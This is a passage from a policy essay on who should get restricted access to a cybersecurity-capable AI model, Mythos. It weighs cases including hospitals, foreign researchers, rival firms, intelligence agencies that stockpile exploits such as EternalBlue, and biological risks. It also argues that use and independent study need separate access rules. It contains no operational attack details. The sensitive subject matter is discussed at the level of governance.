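Less famous maintainers may struggle to get generous access even to ordinary models. Anthropic offers open-source contributors six months of free use of its public product. A library author can qualify with 500 dependent repositories, 100 dependent packages or 200,000 monthly downloads. These counts can miss an old library that manufacturers copy directly into their devices, although Anthropic also accepts contributors on other grounds. Premise 3 is easy to satisfy for these maintainers, who are left out because nobody has noticed how important their code is.

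### A hospital in a country with no partner

Suppose a small hospital has two IT staff and no organisation in its country has access to Mythos. Refusing the hospital direct access is defensible, because the model would probably do it little good. The hospital may not own the code it runs or be able to take its systems offline to update them.

Leaving the hospital without help is harder to defend. Ee and Kraprayoon think that hospitals like this have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets. Cheap AI attacks could end that protection. The hospital benefits when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product it uses, and from any delay before criminals get a similar model. But it also needs advice on which flaws matter most and how to shield equipment it can't patch. American hospitals may get help from a government programme investing more than $40 million in automated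 repair tools for them. A country with no partner may have no equivalent. The argument therefore supports giving access to at least one national agency or security provider in such a country, with the hospital as its client.

### A university researcher abroad

The June export order shut out every foreign academic. In effect, it used nationality to judge intention, although nationality is a very weak indicator of intention. The September restriction on the newer Mythos 5.1 had a similar effect on institutions because it limited access to US organisations, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one.

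Excluding such researchers also weakens the defence. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that a few dozen companies lack the specialist knowledge to examine everything. An attacker who understood medical devices or industrial controls could use the model's reasoning to probe systems that Anthropic's engineers would not know how to audit. The essay recommends structured access for academics and specialists, including those who work in less common languages. A foreign university can vouch for its staff and secure their accounts, so premise 3 can hold across a border. If a hostile state could force a university to hand over its account, the developer can refuse that university without excluding everyone of that nationality.

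### A competing AI company

Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's rivals, but they maintain software that billions of people use. They belong in the group under premises 1 to 4, and Anthropic included them.

A rival with access could train its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation. The developer has a legitimate interest in preventing this, but that interest is commercial, and calling it a security concern would be misleading unless the rival was likely to release an unsafe copy. A contract that bans training on the outputs addresses the concern more directly than excluding the rival does.

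Exclusion also harms large rivals least, because they can use their own models, whereas a start-up that sells security tools could lose its customers. The developer should therefore not be the only judge of whether a competitor qualifies. An outside body could hear disputes without seeing either company's trade secrets, since it would mainly need to know what software the applicant protects and how well the applicant secures its accounts.

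### An intelligence agency

The IAPS plan names America's NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among the most important defenders. The NSA protects government networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones. The plan's footnotes mention EternalBlue, a Microsoft Windows exploit that the NSA had used since at least 2012. Microsoft didn't fix the underlying flaw until 2017. The exploit leaked, and attackers used it that year in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

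An agency with a Mythos-class model could find many such flaws and has a reason to keep the best ones secret. The agency is then both a defender and an attacker, which weakens premise 3, because that premise depends on each organisation being only one of the two. Secrecy also weakens premise 2, because anyone else who finds the same flaw can still exploit it.

The developer could make access conditional on the agency reporting every flaw it finds to the software's maker. The existing US procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose lets officials keep some secret for national security. A company would struggle to enforce a stricter rule against its own government, especially one that badly wants the model. Futurism reports that the Pentagon's technology chief called Mythos a "separate national security moment" even while the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain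 risk.

Developers can still supply an agency's defensive branch separately, and that is probably the best compromise. But defensive and offensive work are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI, for example, supported a NATO-linked exercise in which participants built and deployed AI agents for "cyber operations", a term that usually covers attack as well as defence. Restricted access is much harder to justify as a public benefit if a member uses the model to collect exploits, though a government might defend that use on military grounds.

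### Whether the argument carries over to biology

Ee and Kraprayoon expect other dangerous abilities, including biological ones, to raise similar problems of adaptation, despite differences in speed and timing. Those differences greatly weaken the second premise. A defender who finds a software flaw can remove it before an attacker uses it. A scientist who finds a way to make a virus more dangerous cannot make everyone immune to it, and the discovery may help someone build the virus.

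Vaccines also take a long time to develop and distribute. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccines arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast, and billions of people then had to receive them. Eleven months is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading models in cybersecurity. Defenders with a head start in biology might not even know which virus to prepare for, since nobody can make a specific vaccine for a virus that an attacker has yet to design.

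A strong case for restricting biological abilities must therefore rest on denial and delay. The harm could be far worse than a cyberattack and impossible to reverse, so even a modest reduction in its probability may justify a long restriction. Governments could use the time to improve disease surveillance, stockpile protective equipment and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures take years, so premise 4 has to hold for years too. Publishing the weights of a model with such abilities would do lasting damage to this strategy, whereas in cybersecurity, defenders might have fixed many of the flaws by the time a model's weights were published.

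The first premise currently has less support in biology. Anthropic's test on the outer shells of viruses was an early warning sign, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Restriction also does serious harm if it delays new drugs, and vetting is harder than in cybersecurity. Narrow restrictions on the most dangerous work, with vetted access for institutions that need it, are easier to justify than sending most biology questions to a weaker model.

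### Restricting use and restricting study

The argument so far concerns using a model, meaning running it on real software or biological problems. Studying a model means measuring what it can do, testing its safeguards or checking its developer's claims. The argument for restricting use does not automatically justify restricting study, because a tester can work on a simulated network instead of attacking real systems, and can publish totals instead of working exploits.

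The case for restricting use depends on outside study, because premise 1 is a claim about a model's abilities, and the public cannot judge it if only the developer has measured those abilities. Restricted access makes claims such as Anthropic's about Mythos hard to verify, which Ee and Kraprayoon count among its drawbacks. If UK AISI had not tested Mythos Preview in April, Sacks's charge of exaggeration would have been much harder to answer. When the institute did not test Mythos 5.1, the public lost a check on whether that model needed the same restrictions. Conner says it is an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, so this could happen again.

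Studying these models carries risks, as UK AISI's accident with live internet access showed. Attackers could also learn a new method from a leaked test report. These risks justify sealed test environments, secure accounts and a short delay before publication, but not excluding a tester because its findings might embarrass the developer or because it works for an allied government.

The two kinds of access need separate rules. A defender should have to show which systems it protects and that it has permission to test them. A researcher should have to show a sound method and a safe place to run the model, but should not have to own critical infrastructure or be one of the developer's customers. Some people will need both kinds of access, such as a medical-device specialist who wants to find flaws in insulin pumps and measure how much the model helped.
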